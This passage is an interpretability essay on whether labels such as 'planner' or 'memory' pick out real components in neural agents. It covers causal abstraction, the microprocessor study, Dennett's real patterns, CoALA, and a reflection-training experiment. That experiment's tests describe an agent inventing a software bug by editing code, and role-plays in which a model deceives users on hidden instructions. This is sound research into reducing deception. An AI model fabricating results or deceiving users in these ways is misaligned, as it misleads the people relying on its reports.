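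### Restricting the maps and testing them

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, a system implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps, and they warn that a permissive class may lead to too many claims about what the system represents. Linear maps gave sensible results in the experiment on names, where their scores roughly followed the model's progress during training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. The restriction could also miss real parts, since researchers have trained small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly.

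*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also mislead, by connecting causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter maps, limited to rotations, failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more expressive maps.

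It therefore helps to test a map on interventions it wasn't fitted to. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) states that a causal abstraction is only as strong as the set of interventions for which it holds. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Likewise, the lookup table for network 1 has no entry for a fifth question, such as how long the older bridge is. But for network 2, a researcher could predict that reversing the first number would make the network give the other bridge's length. The new cases have to differ enough from the old ones, though, because the flexible maps did generalise to similar examples.

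Sutter and colleagues trained their maps specifically to make the interventions succeed. Some of the best evidence for planning and working memory doesn't depend on such training. Gurnee and colleagues derived the "spider" vector from general prompts, without fitting it to questions about legs. Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban probes to predict moves, and only afterwards used the same vectors to redirect the agent. An overly flexible map is a poor explanation for either result. It's a more serious concern when researchers fit a direction to one kind of prompt and then test it only on similar prompts.

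Passing such tests doesn't make something a separate module. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under interventions even if we don't know where the network represents each variable.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In their 2017 paper "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. They simulated the 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that ran early home computers and games consoles. They treated the transistors as neurons and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours.

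When they removed transistors one at a time, most were necessary for all three games or for none, but some were necessary for only one. Each of those does a small electrical job that the other games happened not to need, but a neuroscientist who didn't know this might have concluded that some transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. The analyses found a good deal of structure in the data, but they didn't recover the chip's actual organisation into registers, an arithmetic unit and so on.

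If removing part of an agent impairs only one ability, that doesn't justify naming the part after that ability. Suppose removing a few attention heads stops the bridge agent from ordering its searches sensibly but leaves its other abilities intact. Those heads may be the agent's planner, or they may provide something much more basic that ordering relies on. Testing their role in different kinds of task would help to distinguish these possibilities.

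But the study is also a problem for the descriptive view. The 6502 does contain registers and an arithmetic unit, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the failed analyses that these names were only descriptions. A failed search for a planner is therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't have one.

The chip's true labels would have passed a test in which we change what a part stores and check whether the chip's behavior changes to match. If we write a different number into a register, the next addition uses that number. To run this test, we first have to guess that a certain group of transistors stores a number, and removing transistors one by one doesn't reveal this. Replacing "spider" with "ant", or rewriting a route in Sokoban, is closer to this test than to most of what Jonas and Kording tried.

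### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a middle position on questions like this in *Real Patterns* (1991). He held that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it item by item. One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule. A glider is a group of five cells whose shape reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Nothing in the grid moves, but someone who tracks gliders can predict what will happen with far less work than someone who calculates every cell.

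We can apply this to an agent with some invented numbers. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions, each one of four equally common kinds. Listing them takes 2 bits per action, or 2,000 bits. Now suppose that the description "it looks up whatever its plan needs next" predicts the right kind of action 90% of the time, and that the errors are spread evenly over the other three kinds. Recording where the description goes wrong, and what happened instead, takes

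−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.1 log₂ 3 ≈ 0.63 bits per action

or about 630 bits. If stating the description itself takes another 200 bits, the total is 830 bits, less than half the length of the list. The plan is then a real pattern in the agent's behaviour. This counts against the word "only" in the descriptive view, because on Dennett's account a description this efficient has captured something real.

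Being able to describe an agent's behaviour efficiently as planning doesn't show that the agent has a planner inside. A person who crosses town by turning towards the church tower at every corner leaves a path that we could describe very efficiently as a planned route. Dennett also allows that two people may see different patterns in the same data, each with its own mixture of simplicity and error. We therefore can't use his account to determine which of two algorithms a network uses.

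Geiger and colleagues face a similar trade-off when they discuss mistakes. They adopt an account of representation on which an internal state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. If the bridge agent's activations encode the north bridge as older when it isn't, this error should help explain why the agent looks up the wrong designer. But a more complicated algorithm that includes the error would fit the network's behaviour perfectly, and by that algorithm the agent would have made no mistake. To say that the agent got something wrong, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

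A label that summarises behaviour helps researchers predict more behaviour of the same kind. A label that names a part of the system should also help them predict the effect of an untried change inside it. On a clear day, the walker's path fits both "planning a route" and "following the tower". A comparable experiment would be to hide the tower in fog. She could carry on if she had planned a route, but she would be lost if she was only following the tower.

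Passing this kind of test is informative because labels can fail it. In the Sokoban network, the label "planner" passes, since overwriting part of a route in the network changes the agent's moves. "Separate evaluator" would fail because researchers can't remove the network's evaluations of routes without also changing the routes.

### CoALA's categories as a guide

Sumers and colleagues considered in 2023 how better models would affect their own categories. They imagined a GPT-N that does everything in its context window, where it lists the possible actions, simulates and evaluates each one, and keeps its entire long-term memory as text. They also imagined a GPT-N+1 that does the same work in its neurons, without writing down any reasoning. They thought both unlikely in the immediate future, but suggested that even in the most extreme case, their framework, CoALA, could help people discover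 and interpret the model's "implicit circuits".

Under this modest claim, the labels are hypotheses about what to look for, and hypotheses of this kind have helped several searches succeed. Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner for Sokoban would represent future moves square by square, and found such representations. Gurnee and colleagues took their hypothesis from a theory of the human brain.

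CoALA's categories can also mislead researchers, because anyone who searches with them starts with an algorithm and then looks for parts of the network that match it. Méloux and colleagues used this strategy and found perfect matches for two different algorithms. CoALA's decision cycle also separates proposing an action from evaluating it, while the Sokoban network uses some of the same kernels for both. Researchers who use the categories would do well to also test at least one rival description.

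Sumers and colleagues also suggest a less demanding use, which is compatible with the descriptive view. The categories may help sort the tasks on which agents succeed or fail, and identify code that would make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, if an agent keeps forgetting early results, an engineer can add a file for notes whether or not the model has an internal memory component.

### A prediction about training

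In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether their own label could predict something new. If a model's silent reasoning passes through representations of words it might say, then changing what the model would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to say anything. They called their method counterfactual reflection training and tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5:

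1. They took 10,000 tasks, had the model start on them, and stopped each attempt at a random turn.
2. They added a question at that point asking the model to reflect, such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about.
3. They gave the original model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
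4. They removed the principles from the text and trained the model to produce the reflection. Only the tokens of the reflection counted towards training, so the model never practised behaving better in the task itself.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up by editing the code. The model had to write a progress report. The other test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to win more business. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

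After training, more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared in the J-space while the model read these prompts. To test whether these words mattered, Gurnee and colleagues removed, in both the original and the trained model, the directions for such words that had become more active, 176 for the invented bugs and 63 for the role-plays.

| Average deception score | Original model | Trained model | Original, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
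|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the invented bugs, removing the directions undid most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. We would expect this if the training had worked through the J-space.

The role-plays give much weaker support. Ablation raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, a rise equal to about half the improvement from training. The original model also became more deceptive, so part of the rise may come from an effect that the ablation has on any model. Removing the directions from both models narrowed the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the improvement depends on J-space directions missing from their list of words, or on changes that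 the lens doesn't detect.

The better behaviour alone isn't strong evidence for a workspace, because training a model to write about honesty might make it more honest for many reasons. Gurnee and colleagues relate their result to earlier findings that models apply what they learned from one text in situations where that text is absent. The ablation is more informative because it tested a claim about where in the network the improvement would be. It would be more convincing if removing an equal number of unrelated but equally active directions made no difference. The test on invented bugs also had only 27 transcripts.

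A similar experiment could test the word "planner". Researchers could interrupt an agent at random points and train it to describe a sensible order for its remaining steps, without rewarding any of its actions. The agent might then order its searches better when nobody interrupted it, and return to its earlier order once the researchers removed the sub-goals that training had added to its activations. If both happened, calling the agent a "planner" would have predicted an effect that a summary of its past behaviour could not.
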